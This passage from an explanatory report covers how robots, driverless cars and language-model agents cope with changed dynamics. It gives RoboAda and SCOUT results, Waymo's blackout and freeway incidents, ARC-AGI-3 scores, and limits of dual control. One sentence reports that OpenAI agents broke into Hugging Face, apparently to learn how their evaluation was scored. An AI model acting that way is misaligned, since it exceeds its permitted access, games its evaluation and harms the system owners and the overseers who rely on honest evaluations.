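- the robot scales or shifts every command by a fixed amount;
- the response depends on the robot's state, for example because it has picked up a heavy object.

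An explanation gains weight only by predicting new movements before the method uses them to update its estimates.

When RoboAda is sure that the robot scales its commands, it multiplies them by the cautious controller's factor, m/(m² + P), where m is now its estimate of the scale and P is the variance of that estimate. With m = 0.5 and P = 0.01, it nearly doubles the command. With the same m but P = 0.25, it leaves the command unchanged.

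The table shows the percentage of tasks that two of the five tested policies completed.

| Condition | Cosmos Policy | With RoboAda | OpenVLA-OFT | With RoboAda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic errors in commands | 72.7 | 93.0 | 48.6 | 87.0 |
| Random errors averaging zero | 58.9 | 62.8 | 45.3 | 53.2 |
| Pushes | 45.0 | 57.1 | 17.0 | 19.8 |
| Objects 100 times heavier | 58.0 | 76.5 | 58.5 | 75.0 |
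| Eleven physical changes, average | 25.1 | 73.2 | 26.8 | 62.3 |

Passive adaptation helped most when the change was systematic, because each movement then provided evidence about the next. It helped much less with random errors, which past movements can't predict.

In a comparison on Cosmos Policy, the average success rate was 33.0% without adaptation, 44.8% with an RMA-style method, 52.3% with the best of seven other methods and 69.6% with RoboAda. Those seven methods also failed a test for harm, which allowed a loss of up to five percentage points when nothing had changed. RoboAda passed, probably because it keeps "nothing has changed" as one of its possible explanations.

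A robot can also learn from failed attempts. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of lifting a bar whose weight is unevenly distributed. The direction and size of the bar's tilt indicate where its centre of mass is. The paper's method, SCOUT, predicts the outcome of each attempt and uses the prediction error to update a belief that guides the next one. On a combined measure across five tasks, a method that replans using predicted video needed 1.61 times as many attempts as SCOUT, and a policy that imitates demonstrations needed 2.72 times as many. SCOUT doesn't choose attempts for what they will reveal, so this is passive learning. It works well because a failed attempt in these tasks does no lasting damage.

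*ASID* (2024) identifies dynamics by choosing movements that maximise Fisher information about unknown physical properties. Fisher information measures how strongly the expected data depend on an unknown parameter, relative to the noise. The comparison methods included random movements, which may leave the important property almost untested. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) extends the idea to walking robots. It optimises the commands given to an existing walking policy, such as a sequence of different movements, so that the policy produces informative data.

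RoboAda's tests compare passive methods with one another, and ASID's compare ways of exploring, so neither shows how much identifying movements would add to a good passive method. Such movements would probably help mainly by revealing a change earlier. RoboAda needed four to six command sequences to find the true scale of the robot's response, and by then a robot may already be carrying something fragile. A few identifying movements with an empty gripper could reveal a weak joint, but not the weight of an object the robot hasn't lifted yet.

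### Driverless cars that stopped and cars that kept going

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's driverless cars worked as before, but many ordinary assumptions about traffic depend on working signals. Waymo had programmed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car could also send remote staff a request to confirm that its choice was the safest.

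Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the San Francisco power outage. But eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* reports that the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in groups.

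Requests for help from driverless cars can suddenly overwhelm the remote staff who answer them. If staff can answer 60 requests a minute, they keep up at 50 a minute, with only short waits. At 90 a minute, 300 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front of the queue. Theoretical work on asking for help usually considers one agent at a time, but a power cut makes many cars uncertain at once, so waits are longest when the most cars need help.

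Stopping wasn't a safe fallback for the city's traffic either. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. A single piece of information could also have answered many of the cars' requests. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo's later software update gives the whole fleet more context about regional power cuts, which should reduce the need for requests at each junction.

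The opposite problem occurred in 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reported that several Waymo cars had entered a freeway construction closure, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

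The incidents show that both stopping and proceeding can cause problems. They don't show which is better when a car's software is uncertain, because the hazards were different and a car's behaviour doesn't show how uncertain its software was. If the cars entered the closure because their software assigned a high probability to the road being open, a rule to ask when unsure would not have stopped them.

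Overall safety figures don't show how well driverless cars handle changed conditions. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But most of those miles were presumably in ordinary conditions, so the average could stay very good even if the cars handled a rare type of road closure badly.

### Games whose rules an agent has to discover

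Language-model agents combine a language model with software that lets it take actions. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well such agents learn unfamiliar rules. It consists of interactive games without instructions, so an agent has to act to find out what its actions do. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal among the abilities the benchmark is meant to test.

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early version of the benchmark with six games. Each game had eight to ten levels, and each new level introduced new mechanics. Agents were ranked by the number of levels they completed, then by the number of actions they took. An agent could take up to 96,000 actions in a game, so it could experiment extensively.

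When the ARC Prize Foundation released the full ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading AI models scored below 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). That November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The model was the same, so the setup accounted for the difference of about 30 points.

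These scores show that language-model agents can now learn unfamiliar rules through their own actions, but not whether an agent would notice an unannounced change in rules it already knows. A new level is a clear sign that something may be different, whereas an updated tool may look the same as before.

The games also contain no dangerous actions. A bad move only uses up moves, so trying things out is usually sensible. Suppose an agent has ten untested actions, one of which solves the problem and one of which does permanent damage. If it tries them in random order, it has a 50% chance of doing the damage before it finds the solution. In a game, the same strategy finds the solution within ten moves. A high score therefore doesn't show whether an agent would check for permanent damage first or try everything.

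Outside a game, gathering information can itself breach a limit. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated in August and found that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

### Where dual control does not fit language-model agents

Dual control needs a set of plausible models that includes the true one or one close to it. In the tank, the unknown is a single number. In the F-16, physics limited how much a damaged tail could change the way the aircraft flew. A language-model agent uses websites, programs and other people's accounts, which can change in ways nobody can list in advance.

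Suppose an agent makes a payment and the tool returns no confirmation. The agent considers two explanations: the network failed or the server was briefly unavailable. Either would mean that the payment didn't go through and the agent should try again. But the payment succeeded, and an update has moved the confirmation to a different page, so trying again pays the bill twice. Further evidence can change the odds between the two explanations, but it can't raise the probability of one the agent hasn't considered.

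Kong and colleagues' test for rejecting every model on a list requires an estimate of how large ordinary prediction errors are. This is fairly easy to get for a water level but much harder for a web page or an email reply. In the payment example, the missing confirmation fits both false explanations, so the test would reject neither. The agent would have to check something else, such as the account balance.

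The theory also requires a measurable safety margin. The tank's agent can measure how far the water is from the limit, but no similar distance separates an ordinary email from one that reveals private information. An agent may get no warning that it is close to a breach, and a single step, such as deleting the wrong record, can take it from no harm to irreversible harm.

A list of permitted commands helps only if the commands still do what they did when the list was written. Suppose an agent may archive old files but not delete them. If an update makes the archive command erase files after a day, the agent can permanently destroy files while following its permissions. As with the safety certificates discussed earlier, the permission depends on an outdated model.

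Language-model agents also have difficulty estimating the value of a test, which the tank's controller can calculate before it acts. An agent can describe what it expects to learn from opening a file or calling a tool, but it usually has no explicit probability distribution from which to calculate the value of that information. Any confidence it expresses may also not match how often it is right.

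Many digital actions, such as sending an email, have no smaller version, whereas Grauer could reduce the test inputs by 30% when they disturbed the aircraft too much. An agent can sometimes reduce the number of things an action affects, for instance by changing one record before changing ten thousand. It can also inspect the system without changing anything, or try the action on a copy. The copy is informative only if it has changed in the same way as the original, and a test server may still be running an older version.
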